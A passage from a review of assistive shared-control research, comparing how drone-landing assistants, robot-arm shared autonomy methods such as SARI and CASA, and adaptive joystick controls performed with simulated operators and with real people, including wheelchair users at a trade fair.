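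The assistant raised one group's success rate by about 48 percentage points in the browser and another group's by about 47 on the physical drone. The two results probably matched by coincidence, because the assistant, the controls and the arrangement of the platforms had all changed in between.

### Why the result carried over

With the assistant, landing performance barely depended on the pilot's skill. In simulation, assisted landing errors hardly varied with β. Among real participants, experience with drones and joysticks predicted how well they landed alone, but not how well they landed with help. The least successful assisted participant landed 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the most successful unassisted participant. If assisted performance barely depends on skill, a simulated population can have the wrong mix of skills and still predict how well real users will do with the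 assistant.

This was possible because the task was narrow. About 96% of the unassisted failures came from misjudging depth and stopping short of the platform or overshooting it. β represents this weakness, which cameras looking straight down at the platform don't have. The simulated pilots may therefore have needed to resemble people in little else. They behaved quite differently from people during unaided descents, when people made a series of hesitant corrections that the simulated pilots never made. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment in the first two stages tested it.

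Backman and colleagues credit much of the assistant's performance to its simulated pilots, and they tested part of this explanation. They trained a second assistant on the older two-trait pilots and compared the two over 1,000 simulated landings. The assistant trained on four-trait pilots succeeded in 96.4% and the one trained on two-trait pilots in 81.6%, mostly because the latter tended to land slightly off the platform. The two-trait pilots had never pushed back against it during training. However, the test used four-trait pilots, which favours the assistant trained with them, and no people flew with the two-trait assistant. The four-trait assistant also landed more accurately than two rival methods when tested with the simulated pilots designed for those methods.

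None of these tests separates the effect of the pilots' variety from the effect of their rules' realism. Doing so would require training an assistant on a single four-trait pilot, or on a handful. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark of simulated assistive robots, includes an experiment closer to this. A robot trained with five simulated partners did markedly worse with 625 unfamiliar ones. The gap shrank when training included more partners, or when the researchers drew the partners evenly from the population instead of picking the five that cared most about speed. So variety seems to help, at least when the unfamiliar partners are also simulated.

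The evidence about the cameras is better because it comes from the real room. Backman and colleagues trained three versions of the image module and ran them on 65,338 views recorded while the participants flew. The version trained with 500 surface materials, changing light and artificial camera noise misjudged distances by 0.035 metres on average. The average error was 0.039 metres for a version trained with far less variety and 0.051 metres for one trained without the noise.

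Measuring landing success also made transfer easier. Success is simple to define, and people who fail half the time have a lot of room to improve. If participants had already been landing successfully 95% of the time without help, the simulation could easily have been wrong about whether the assistant helped at all. The 98% success rate also provides little evidence about whether simulation can rank assistants correctly, because people flew with only one, and two good designs would have been hard to tell apart so close to the maximum.

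With the assistant, participants' average error grew from 0.08 metres in the earlier landings to 0.11 in the last four, which also included four of the five failures. They flew faster, aimed more carelessly and described themselves as "reckless", whereas without the assistant they improved with practice. Backman and colleagues suspect that some were exploring the assistant's limits because little was at stake. Whatever the cause, the simulation could not have predicted this decline, because each simulated pilot made only one landing and so had no time to learn that the assistant would rescue it.

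### Harder missions

Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023) broadened the task in *From Novice to Skilled*. Pilots now had to photograph up to two platforms before landing on another, turning the drone to line it up with each one. The assistant was not told which platform came next or whether the pilot meant to photograph it or land there. The team again trained the assistant only on simulated pilots.

Twenty-nine people flew a physical drone through six missions under each of three conditions: with the assistant alone, with red and green lights that the assistant controlled, and with a headset that overlaid the drone's height and heading on their view. Ten came back the following week to fly the same missions without help.

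| Success rate | Simulated pilots alone | People alone | Simulated pilots with assistant | People with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 48.8% | 16.7% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Photographing | 22.6% | 54.3% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

(Figures for assisted people are averages over the three conditions.) With the assistant, the forecasts were within about two points of people's actual results on both tasks. Without it, they were about 32 points too low for photographing and about 32 points too high for landing. Simulated pilots did much worse at photographing than at landing, and people did the opposite. Simulation therefore predicted that the assistant would help more with photographing (by 72 points, against 49 for landing), but it helped people far more with landing (by 79 points, against 42 for photographing).

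Only ten people provided the unaided figures, and they had already practised with the assistant, so the exact rates are uncertain. But practice should have improved their landings, bringing the rates closer to the forecast. The results are consistent with a strong assistant hiding differences between simulated and real pilots. A team that used these simulated pilots to decide where people most needed help would have chosen the wrong task.

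The success rates also do not show a safety problem. During the assisted missions, an automatic system that took over when the drone strayed too far stepped in 119 times, compared with once in the entire earlier study. Only about 46 of the 1,131 assisted tasks failed, so most of these interventions probably did not affect the success rate. People often lost track of which way the drone was facing and flew it in the wrong direction. The simulated pilots began by turning the drone to a set heading, whereas people used at least four strategies, some of which the simulation lacked.

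The results for the lights were more encouraging. Backman and colleagues had programmed some simulated pilots to ease off the controls at a red light and go ahead at a green one, others to wait for green before finishing a task, and others to ignore the lights. The assistant learned from these reactions when to show each colour. Nobody explained the colours to the human participants, but most waited for green. Participants finished the photographing tasks about 19% faster with the lights than with the assistant alone, and they liked the condition with lights best of the three. The assistant had learned to use the lights entirely from simulated pilots, but people still understood them, presumably because the programmed reactions followed a convention they already knew.

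All of these human tests were done in a laboratory, where motion-capture cameras tracked the drone's exact position. Backman also flew the same mission outdoors, with only an onboard camera to estimate position, 20 times with the assistant and 20 times without. The assistant still helped, raising landing success from 45% to 80% and photographing success from 62.5% to 85%. But both assisted rates were more than ten points below those of the indoor participants, even though Backman had helped design the system. Backman and colleagues blame the lower rates on poorer position estimates, which made the drone drift and respond late.

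## Robot-arm assistance tested on simulated operators and then on people

The designers of the drone assistants knew in advance that a pilot would want to land on a platform or photograph one. A robot arm's owner may want to do tasks its designers didn't anticipate, such as opening a fridge or stirring a pan, and an arm that isn't prepared for those tasks can get in the way. *SARI* (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction) presents an arm that learns tasks as its user repeats them, and tests it on simulated operators and then on 21 people.

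### How the arm learns a repeated task

Like the arm that Collier and colleagues tested, this one follows a weighted average of the person's command and its own. The arm's share of control, β, ranges from 0 to 1. (In the drone studies, β stood for a pilot's proficiency.) Three neural networks produce the arm's command and β.

One network compresses the person's commands so far, along with the arm's position at each moment, into a few numbers that represent the task. Its input excludes the arm's own commands, so that the arm's own motion doesn't count as evidence of what the person wants. A second network turns those numbers and the arm's current position into a command. The developers train the two networks together on past recordings to predict the person's next command from the earlier ones.

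The remaining network determines how much the arm relies on the result. It is trained to distinguish real recordings from artificially bent copies. When the person's current command resembles the recordings, β rises and the arm takes over much of the motion. Otherwise, β falls toward 0 and the person has control. Between uses, the arm adds the new recordings and retrains all three networks.

### An operator made of Gaussian noise

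The simulated operator heads straight for its goal, with random errors:

a_H ~ N(g − s, σ²)

Here a_H is the operator's command, g is the goal, s is the arm's position, and σ is the typical size of an error. If the goal is 0.5 metres away and σ is 0.1, commands average 0.5, and about two-thirds fall between 0.4 and 0.6. For more complicated tasks, the developers added the same kind of noise to the ideal command. The simulated operator never switches goals or adjusts to the assistance.

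With such a simple operator, it is possible to calculate what happens when the arm mistakes a new goal, g*, for a familiar one, g. On average the arm stops where the two commands cancel:

β(g − s) + (1 − β)(g* − s) = 0

Solving for s shows that the arm stops β · |g* − g| from the new goal. If β stays at 0.6 and the two objects are 10 cm apart, the arm stops 6 cm from the right one. A new goal far from any familiar one is less of a problem, because the commands look unfamiliar and β falls. In tests with simulated operators, the measured errors closely matched the theory when β was below its limit and were smaller than the theoretical maximum when β reached that limit.

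The calculation holds only if the operator's commands weaken as the arm nears the goal. But a person who sees the arm stall 6 cm away can push the joystick further, until it reaches its stop.

### Results with simulated operators

In most of these tests, a program acted as the operator of a physical arm. In one, the operator steered toward one of three objects for half a second and left the arm to finish. With SARI, the arm ended up closer to the correct object than with a method that had no separate network for recognising tasks. In another, the operator opened a drawer that the arm already knew. SARI reduced "human effort", roughly the share of the task during which the operator was giving commands, even as the commands became noisier. Reaching for an unfamiliar cup took no more effort with SARI than without assistance.

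The developers also asked how many tasks one arm could learn. In a fully virtual test, accuracy stayed about the same as the number of goals rose to 20. They then taught a physical arm up to eight kitchen skills, such as stabbing a piece of fruit and pushing a bowl, and measured regret:

regret = best possible reward − reward actually earned

Regret is the gap between the score of a perfect run and the arm's score. If a perfect run earns 10 and the arm earns 7, the regret is 3. Regret rose as the arm learned more skills, but stayed lower than a rival method's. The developers say it rose because skills need more help than simple reaching does, and because different skills pass through similar positions, which makes it hard to tell which one the operator has started.

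### What people tested and what they didn't

Ten non-disabled people first used a joystick to reach for a notepad and a roll of tape, both already known targets for the arm. SARI reduced their effort about as much as an established method that had been given both locations. The participants then taught the arm to reach for a cup and open a drawer. After six repetitions, opening the drawer with SARI took significantly less effort than opening it unaided. When participants went back to the cup, notepad and tape, an arm trained on all the tasks did about as well as one trained only on the task being tested.

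Ten other people, also non-disabled, used the robot arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup and stir. They compared SARI with unaided control and with CASA, a method that Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*. On familiar tasks, people gave the least input when using SARI, and it opposed their commands less often than CASA did. On unfamiliar tasks, SARI handed back control, but CASA did not and slowed people down. Nine of the ten preferred SARI.

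The pilot participant, a disabled adult who uses robot arms daily, completed six trials in an hour while watching by video link. SARI again reduced the input needed, but the arm had already learned all the tasks, so the pilot couldn't show whether SARI would hand back control on a new one.

| Finding with simulated operators | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Less effort on familiar tasks | Supported in both studies and the pilot |
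| Hands back control on new tasks | Supported for two kitchen tasks |
| Learning new goals doesn't spoil old ones | Supported with four tasks in all |
| Performance falls as skills accumulate | Untested |
| Assistance tolerates noisier commands | Untested, since nobody varied the noise |
| A new goal near a familiar one causes the largest errors | Untested |
| SARI beats three other imitation-learning methods | Untested, since people used none of the three |

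The main effects went in the same direction in the simulated and human tests. Unaided control was the only baseline the two tests shared, so it isn't possible to compare how they rank competing assistants.

The lack of a test with more skills matters most for daily life, because an owner would soon teach the arm more than four things. The cooking study went up to three skills, but participants never went back to an earlier skill, such as dropping the lemon, once the arm had learned a later one, such as pouring or stirring. In the other study, people did revisit earlier tasks, but these were all simple goals, for which simulation had predicted no decline.

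### People steering a virtual arm

Zurek and colleagues couldn't run a physical study of CASA during the pandemic, so in their evaluation 11 people used a keyboard to steer a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm.

CASA compares the person's path with the best path to each goal or skill it knows:

confidence = t · k / (2 · (λ + extra cost))

The extra cost is how much worse the person's path is than the ideal one, assuming the remainder is completed perfectly. Here t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions in a command, and λ is a constant. The person's share of control is 1 divided by the confidence, capped at 1. The person has a quarter of the control at a confidence of 4 and all of it at 1 or below.

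Many earlier methods estimate which known goal is most probable, and they go wrong when the person wants something else. The probabilities of the known goals must add up to 1, so the least unlikely one can look almost certain. In a demonstration by Zurek and colleagues, one such method soon took all control away from the user.

With a familiar goal, participants made fewer keypresses and smaller errors with CASA than alone. With an unfamiliar goal or an unfamiliar pouring task, CASA reduced its help, and participants did about as well as they did unaided. They did significantly worse with an older method that blended in help toward the nearest known goal. After each participant demonstrated pouring five times, CASA made that task easier too. Smoothness was a misleading measure in the pouring task. The older method scored well on it, apparently because it moved the arm smoothly to the wrong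 place and kept participants from pouring.

This design can show how people respond when the assistance gets their intent wrong and whether they find it useful, which tests with a simulated Gaussian operator can't. It still leaves open whether the benefit carries over to a physical arm. Zurek and colleagues note that the simulator doesn't reproduce the difficulty of steering a real arm with a joystick, and that CASA could mistake a very noisy operator for someone attempting a new task. Together, these caveats suggest that CASA might give up control too readily on a real arm.

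In the cooking study, CASA instead stayed close to its maximum permitted confidence during unfamiliar tasks. This may not be a failure of transfer, because much more than the setting had changed. SARI's developers had written their own version of CASA, capped the arm's share of control at 0.6, and chosen new tasks. Dropping a lemon and pouring soup both begin with picking something up and carrying it to the pan, which may have made them hard to tell apart. Running the original software on a physical arm, with the original tasks, would have been a much better test of the simulator.

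### A simulated operator built from recordings

Sha and colleagues built their simulated operator from recordings of a person controlling a robot arm. The person moved a small "teacher" arm, and a full-sized arm copied it while picking up and fitting mechanical parts. The recordings could include failures. The simulated operator matches recorded commands by position, rotation and grip, and replays 5 to 15 of them at a time.

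They also used the recordings to build the simulator, tuning its controllers, friction and the objects' centres of mass until the simulated motion matched the real motion. The assistant then learned by trial and error to add a small correction to each of the operator's commands. It earned a reward for finishing the task and lost points for dropping the part, pressing too hard, tilting the gripper or making large corrections. During training, the computer varied the controllers and added errors of a few millimetres to the objects' positions. The assistant was then used on the physical arm without further training.

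Sixteen male students tried the assistance. Twelve beginners fitted either a gear or a peg, and four experienced operators threaded a nut. Success rates rose on all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nut, though the nut result comes from only 20 attempts with each method. People also generally finished faster and reported less effort.

Sha and colleagues had also tested the assistant in simulation on five different operators. The table shows how much the assistant changed each operator's score, where a score of 1 means the job was finished.

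| Simulated operator | Gear | Peg | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.13 |
| Laggy | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Noisy | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.45 |
| Imitation network, from recordings | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Replayed recordings | +0.13 | +0.14 | +0.65 |

The assistant improved scores on all three tasks with both operators built from recordings, and it also helped people with all three. With the expert and laggy operators, it slightly lowered scores on the peg task. Those operators had little room to improve, since they scored 0.99 and 0.94 on that task without help, and people evidently had more. This is modest evidence for fitting simulated operators to recordings. The assistant had trained with the replayed recordings, so its large gains with that operator were to be expected. The simulated scores also measure progress through a task, while the human study reports success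 rates, so it is impossible to tell which operator came closest to the human results.

The study doesn't directly test whether a fitted operator predicts people better than an invented one. Beginners used two assistants on the gear task, one trained with the replayed recordings and one with the imitation network. They did better with the first, but both assistants were trained with fitted operators. The first had also scored higher in simulation, both with the laggy operator (0.99 against 0.96) and with the noisy one (0.96 against 0.91). A direct test would have people and every simulated operator use the same assistants, with success measured the same way.

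Results from machines other than robot arms are inconclusive. Schaff and Walter's imitation pilots, built from recordings of people, almost never landed, but the pilots that Backman and colleagues invented closely predicted the results of assisted drone landings.

### Assistance changes what people do

Recordings of people working without assistance show what they do when the arm follows every command. With an assistant, the same command has a different result, and people notice the difference. Aronson and Short (2024) use the term "stationarity" assumption for the belief that users behave the same way with assistance as without it, in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*.

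Twenty-four people popped moving bubbles on a screen by steering a very fast spiked ball. They steered alone, shared control equally with a program, or let the program do all the steering and use their keypresses only as clues to the target. When steering alone, they aimed carefully at particular bubbles. With equal control, many aimed at clusters and left the fine work to the program. With the program in charge, some pressed keys at random. The recorded keypresses support these accounts, because the total change in steering direction fell as the program took more control.

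Aronson and Short then had 30 passers-by use a physical arm to pick up a cup of sweets while harmful "assistance" pulled the arm toward empty spots. Even with control split equally, they succeeded in 35% of their first 120 attempts, and they improved with practice. Several first looked for a position above the cup where the arm would stay still, then lowered it. SARI's simulated operator gets stuck where the two commands balance, but these people learned to put that balance point where they wanted it. The tasks were simple, and Aronson and Short caution that people may adapt less well to complicated ones.

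An operator model built from recordings of people working without assistance can fail in two ways. The assistant may move the arm to positions the recordings don't cover, which more recordings or careful replaying can help with. People may also start responding differently in familiar positions, and no number of unassisted recordings can show how. For example, someone who used to line up a peg to the millimetre may now move it roughly toward the hole and wait for the assistant to align it.

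Sha and colleagues told participants using the assistant to "focus on high-level, coarse motions" and let it correct the details, but their simulated operator assumes that people behave the same way with or without help. They suggest updating the operator model during use.

People don't always adapt cooperatively. In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019), participants deliberately drove the assisted system to the edge of safety to see whether it would save them, but were much more cautious without assistance. Adaptation can also affect what an assistant learns. One of SARI's participants had stopped giving commands by the end because the arm carried on correctly without them. SARI learns by imitating commands, so its developers suggest storing only sessions in which the person corrects the arm.

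Some researchers build adaptation into the assistant's model of its user. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) and found that people and robot performed better together than when the robot followed people's preferences. The method in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) keeps several candidate models of how the user reasons and weighs them against what happens during use. The same ideas could improve simulated operators, but researchers would still need to record people using an assistant, perhaps an early version, to learn how they adapt to it.

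Another approach is to train the assistant on a crude simulated user and then keep training it during real use. In *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm on simulated commands that pointed the right way along each axis but had random strength. Ten people then used a version that updated after every attempt, and ten others used one that stayed fixed. With the updating version, the average time to pour cereal fell from 92.1 seconds on the first attempt to 47.9 on the fourth, when it was significantly faster than the fixed version. However, the main difference from the arm's training was a shelf that the training had not included. Where people had overridden the arm to get around the shelf, Tao and colleagues replaced the detour with a straight path and paired it with new simulated commands, so the update taught the arm about the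 shelf but little about how people steer.

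## Adaptive joystick controls for robot arms, from screen simulation to wheelchair users

SARI and CASA mix the computer's movement with the person's. A group of researchers in Germany has worked on a gentler kind of help, in which the arm moves only when the person pushes the joystick and the computer selects which movement the push produces. They tested it first on a flat drawing of a gripper, then in virtual reality, and then on physical arms, which non-disabled people used in a laboratory and wheelchair users tried at a trade fair. Real people steered at every stage, so the series mainly concerns the setting gap, although the kind of participant also changed.

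### Seven movements on a two-axis joystick

A gripper has seven movements, including opening and closing its fingers, but a joystick that tilts forward and sideways controls only two of them at once. With the classic control, the person presses a button to cycle through four modes. One moves the gripper horizontally, another changes its height and rolls it, another turns it left or right and up or down, and the last opens and closes the fingers.

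*Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) describes interviews with three people who used a robot arm every day. They said they had given up tasks as basic as eating because they had to switch modes so often, and relied on caregivers instead. The same interviewers found that people spent about 18% of their task time changing modes.

Goldau and Frese (2021), in *Learning to Map Degrees of Freedom for Assistive User Control*, proposed replacing the fixed modes with the movements a person is most likely to want at that moment. They describe any joystick control with one equation:

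v = D · u

Here u is the joystick's position, v is the robot's movement, and D is a table of numbers with a column for each joystick axis and a row for each of the robot's movements. With the classic control, every column contains a single 1, so each axis produces one movement. An adaptive column can combine several movements. If it has 0.6 for forward, −0.8 for height and 0 for everything else, one push moves the gripper 6 cm forward for every 8 cm down. With the classic control, the person would have to move the gripper forward in one mode, then switch to another to move it down. When the joystick is in the middle, u is 0 and the arm stays still, whatever the computer predicts.

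To fill in the table, Goldau and Frese recorded people steering with a gamepad that could command every movement at once. They trained a neural network on these recordings to estimate, from a picture of the scene, which movements were likely to come next. The computer then chooses the D that minimizes

E‖V − D · D⁺ · V‖²

V is the movement the person wants, and D · D⁺ · V is the closest movement the joystick can produce, so the formula is the average squared difference between the two. In the solution, the first column of D is the direction in which the likely movements are largest overall, and each later column is the next such direction at right angles to the earlier ones. If most people at this point drive diagonally toward a box, the first joystick axis follows that diagonal, and the second can let the person correct the path.

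### A gain that disappeared in three dimensions

In the 2021 test, 23 people used a keyboard to steer a simulated two-dimensional gripper that could move forward, move sideways, turn and close. They controlled two of these four movements at a time and had to deliver two boxes in each attempt. The adaptive control saved about 21 seconds per attempt on average. People rated it as faster than the standard control but harder to use. The reported statistics imply 138 pairs of attempts, six from each person. Treating these pairs as independent makes the saving look more certain than it is.

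The test's design also made mode switches slow. The program changed modes only after five seconds without input, and some participants complained about the wait and asked for a button. A saving of 21 seconds is about what a person would gain by avoiding four of these waits.

In *Adapt or Perish?*, Kronhardt, Rübner and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to three dimensions and gave people a button. Thirty-nine non-disabled people used their own virtual-reality headsets at home to control a virtual Kinova Jaco, a common assistive arm, and place a block on a target. They tried the classic control and two adaptive ones. The two adaptive controls offered the same movements but used different arrows to show them.

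The two adaptive controls reduced mode switches from 17.9 per trial to 12.9 and 14.2, although a software error left usable counts for only 20 people. Average times were 47.4 seconds with the classic control and 42.6 and 44.0 with the adaptive ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Perceived workload didn't improve either. So the time saving found in one simulation was not replicated in another, even before any tests with a physical arm.

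The time each button press takes may explain much of this. Avoiding five switches saves 25 seconds if each one means a five-second wait, but only about five seconds if pressing the button and checking the new mode takes one second. In their later review, Kronhardt and colleagues explain it differently. Participants found the arm's next movements hard to predict and the suggested combinations hard to understand, which the researchers put down to the control's novelty and complexity.

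The order of the trials supports the point about novelty. People who began with the two-arrow version averaged 57.9 seconds with it and 37.8 with the one-arrow version. Those who began with the one-arrow version went from an average of 54.7 seconds to 33.7 with the two-arrow version. Since both versions moved the arm in the same way, most of the improvement probably came from practice. Times with the classic control were about the same wherever it came in the order. Participants had only one practice trial with each control, so the averages reflect how hard the adaptive control is to learn as well as how fast it is once learned.

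### A redesign that halved the time

Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues (2023), in *In Time and Space*, simplified the control to a single joystick axis. Pushing forward moves the gripper along a light blue arrow, and pulling back reverses it. At any time, the person can press a button to cycle through five suggestions, which the computer keeps updating:

1. The "optimal" suggestion combines moving, turning and using the fingers to reach the block, pick it up or release it on the target.
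2. The adjustment suggestion moves at right angles to the first and leaves the fingers alone, so that the person can correct the gripper's position.
3. The third moves the gripper straight toward the block or target without turning it.
4. The fourth turns the gripper toward the block or target without moving it.
5. The last only opens or closes the fingers.

A dark blue arrow shows the newest optimal suggestion before the person accepts it. In the "Continuous" version, this arrow is always visible. In the "Threshold" version, it appears with a beep and a vibration when the suggestion differs enough from the current movement. Pascher, Goldau and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptiX*, a description of the simulator behind these studies, give the measure of difference:

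d = 1 − (cos θ + 1) / 2

θ is the angle between the two movements, so d is 0 when they agree and 1 when they are opposite. The alert comes at a d of 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

Twenty-four people tried both versions and the classic control in virtual reality. None reported a motor impairment that might affect their reactions. The table compares their results with those from the year before.

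| | 2022 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Practice trials per control | 1 | 8 |
| Measured trials per control | 8 | 24 |
| Time, classic | 47.4 s | 31.0 s |
| Time, adaptive versions | 42.6 s and 44.0 s | 16.5 s and 16.6 s |
| Mode switches, classic | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| Mode switches, adaptive versions | 12.9 and 14.2 | 9.3 and 9.9 |

The redesigned control roughly halved the time and the number of switches. The time averages exclude three participants with extreme results, and the switch counts exclude two. Workload scores, on a scale from 1 to 100, fell from 34.2 to about 23, but people's rankings of the three controls did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). Some found the beeps and vibrations irritating or felt that the Threshold version directed them too much. The classic control gave them the most say over each movement.

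It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new design. The classic control had the same four modes in both studies and was used for much the same task, but participants in 2023 were 16 seconds faster with it. They had more practice and a researcher in the room, which would probably have helped users of the 2022 adaptive controls too, perhaps more than it helped users of the classic one. Testing the old and new adaptive designs on the same people, with equal practice, would show how much the new design helped.

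The quality of the suggestions raises a bigger doubt. In both virtual-reality studies, a script written for this one task generated the suggestions from the exact positions of the gripper and the block or target. The researchers used a script so that an unfinished neural network's mistakes wouldn't affect the comparison. Kronhardt and colleagues compare this to a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a hidden person plays the part of software that doesn't exist yet, and warn that performance with the real software may differ.

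One participant in the 2023 study tried the Threshold version with eyes closed and reported that it worked surprisingly well, which is possible only if the computer already has the right goal. Another relied on the suggestions so much that, when something went wrong, they forgot there were other options. Wrong suggestions could therefore slow people down. Suppose a correct suggestion saves 14 seconds per trial, as in this study, and a wrong one adds 28 seconds while the person notices and recovers. The adaptive control then saves time overall only if it is right in more than two trials out of three. Researchers could measure the actual delay by making the script occasionally aim at the wrong object, which is easy and safe in virtual reality.

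AdaptiX can also drive a physical Jaco arm, copying positions between the virtual and physical arms every tenth of a second. Pascher and colleagues describe this link as free of any "simulation-reality gap". That may fairly describe how commands reach the arm, but the simulated task is still easier than a real one. A virtual block sticks to the gripper as soon as two opposite fingers touch it during closing, and the rest of the arm follows the gripper. These simplifications help users of either control, but the simulation also provides the block's exact position, which helps only the adaptive control and so biases the comparison in its favour.

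### Adaptive and classic control on a physical arm

The 2023 study ended with a call to repeat it on a physical robot. *Probabilistic Combination of Heuristic Behaviors for Shared Assistive Robot Control* (Goldau and Frese, 2024) came closest to doing so. Eighteen non-disabled people used a physical Jaco arm to take two objects from a shelf and put them in a basket, once with the classic control and once with an adaptive one. They steered by tilting their heads and changed modes with a nod or a flick of the head, while smart glasses displayed the arrows.

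The suggestions were now based on images from a camera on the arm's wrist. Goldau and Frese had concluded that learning everything from recordings would be difficult, partly because the camera often captures only a small part of the scene and people do the same task in many different ways. They instead wrote seven simple behaviours, such as approaching an object, closing the fingers when something is between them, and lifting the gripper after a grasp. Each behaviour proposes one or more movements and weights them by how well they suit the situation. The computer then finds the single direction that best fits the weighted mixture.

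Unlike the virtual-reality script, this system has to handle uncertainty about which object the person wants. If two objects lie ahead and the person hasn't shown a preference, the computer suggests moving toward the midpoint between them. Once the person turns a little toward one object, it suggests going straight there. Someone who kept following the first suggestion would pass between the two. The virtual-reality task had only one block, so following the suggestions always led to the right place.

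| | Virtual reality, 2023 | Physical arm, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode switches | About half as many | Clearly fewer |
| Time | About half | Longer for the first object, slightly shorter for the second |
| Workload | Lower | No clear difference |
| Preference | No significant difference | 14 of 18 preferred adaptive |

(All entries compare the adaptive control with the classic one.) The reduction in mode switches carried over to the physical arm, but the halving of time did not. Goldau and Frese show the physical times only in a chart and report no statistical test of them, so the slight advantage on the second object may be due to chance. The virtual-reality study also gave no reason to expect the clear preference for the adaptive control (14 to 4). If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

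Head gestures may explain the preference. Some participants found switching modes with them physically exhausting, so a control with fewer switches could be worth having even if it saved no time. In virtual reality, a switch took one press of a button under the thumb. The benefit of avoiding switches therefore depends on the input device, and each switch may take far more effort for someone with little movement than for a non-disabled student with a game controller.

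The physical study changed the input device, the display, the task and the source of the suggestions, so it was not a fair replication. It also gave people much less practice. People in virtual reality had eight practice trials and 24 measured ones with each control, whereas people with the physical arm had some time to get used to each control, one guided test task and then two objects. They got faster with the adaptive control between the first object and the second, and might have kept improving. The halving of time did not recur with all these changes together, but the results can't show whether the physical arm, the imperfect suggestions or the shortage of practice was responsible.

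### Wheelchair users at a trade fair

Goldau and Frese wrote that their study needed repeating with the people the arm is for. According to *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, only about half of user studies of physically assistive robots include people with the relevant disabilities. Recruitment is slow, and travelling to a laboratory can mean arranging a vehicle and a caregiver and rescheduling meals and medicine. The German team instead took the robot to its users by renting a booth at REHACARE, a large trade fair for rehabilitation and care in Düsseldorf. Over four days, 24 wheelchair users tried the adaptive control.

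*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study in which twenty of the participants had limited use of their arms and hands, and three had none. Sixteen steered with head movements and eight with a joystick, and everyone saw the arrows on smart glasses. After a practice trial with individual help, each person moved between one and four objects from a shelf to a basket. All the participants completed the task, though not always smoothly. The researchers left 12 of the 81 trials out of their timings because of interruptions or major complications.

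Participants understood simple arrows but had trouble with rotations, curved paths and telling forward from backward. They were often unsure what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, and some distrusted the suggestions. Most found the control a strain at first but easier after a short time, though some said they felt mentally overloaded. All expected to master it at home, after anywhere from a few hours to several weeks of practice.

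Some of these problems could not have shown up in the virtual-reality studies, where the arrows were attached to the virtual gripper and people could look at both together. At the fair, people had to look back and forth between the arm and a small transparent display, which was hard to read in the bright hall. Other problems had already come up in the virtual-reality interviews, where participants reported trouble understanding the arrows and needing time to get used to them. The average times did not show these difficulties, so reading the interviews as well as the numbers would have been better preparation for the fair.

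The input device also made a difference. Pascher, Zinta and Gerken (2024) had explored three devices in a preliminary study, *Exploring of Discrete and Continuous Input Control for AI-enhanced Assistive Robotic Arms*, using the existing simulation framework. At the fair, most people who tried large push buttons as a second option preferred them to their first device. Two of the people who used head movements reported stress and physical tension.

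The most important difference between the wheelchair users and the earlier participants may be experience with the classic control. Only five of the 24 people in the 2023 study had ever controlled a robot arm, so for most of them all three controls were new. At the fair, people used to steering an arm with an ordinary joystick struggled to transfer their skills, partly because the adaptive movements kept changing. Someone who has owned an arm for years has learned which way each mode moves it, which gives the classic control an advantage it doesn't have with beginners. A study of beginners may therefore overstate the adaptive control's benefit to current owners, though it may also understate the benefit to people who find every mode switch tiring.

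People at the fair also wanted to stay in charge. When asked how much automation they would like, they most often chose the midpoint of a scale that ended at full automation, and nobody chose the highest levels. Some asked for a way to return to the fixed movements when no suggestion suited them, which the laboratory version had offered but the trade-fair version did not.

Nobody at the fair used the classic control, so the study cannot test the predicted halving of time. Goldau and colleagues had reasons to keep the test short, since participants differed in how quickly they tired and in which devices they could use at all. The study does show that wheelchair users can operate an adaptive control after brief instruction, which is a worthwhile finding. But it did not make the comparison needed to support the paper's conclusion that the control is a "significant enhancement over current best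 practices".

The software at the fair was also given the objects' positions in advance, to avoid recognition errors in the cluttered hall, so people tried the suggestions under better conditions than a home would offer. The laboratory study included the classic control and used camera-based suggestions, but it had no disabled participants. The trade-fair study had the intended users, but no classic condition or camera-based suggestions. Even a small study in which each wheelchair user fetched the same objects with both controls, using camera-based suggestions for the adaptive one, would be a better test of the predicted time saving than either.

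### A simpler remapping, and the limits of one task

*Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a time saving on a physical arm, using a different control. This control changes what the joystick does without having the computer guess what the person wants. In the main mode, tilting the three-axis joystick sideways swings the gripper left or right at the wrist, tilting it forward moves the gripper horizontally in the direction the gripper points, and twisting it changes the gripper's height. A person can therefore steer the gripper around a curve without changing modes.

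In the rotation mode, the gripper copies the joystick's tilt, up to 45 degrees, and returns to its starting angle when the person lets go. Leaving the mode keeps the gripper at its new angle. With the classic control, tilting the joystick sets how fast the gripper rotates, so a person who turns it too far has to steer it back.

Eleven non-disabled people used a physical seven-joint Kinova arm for three kitchen tasks. They compared Point and Go with classic mode switching and a learned mapping, which reduces the arm's movements to two joystick axes and changes what those axes do depending on the arm's position.

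| Average time | Classic | Point and Go | Learned mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a banana to a bowl | 106.9 s | 62.9 s | 51.2 s |
| Fetching and pouring cereal | 135.9 s | 107.0 s | 145.8 s |
| Opening a cabinet | 93.0 s | 60.4 s | 183.5 s |
| All tasks | 111.9 s | 76.8 s | 126.8 s |

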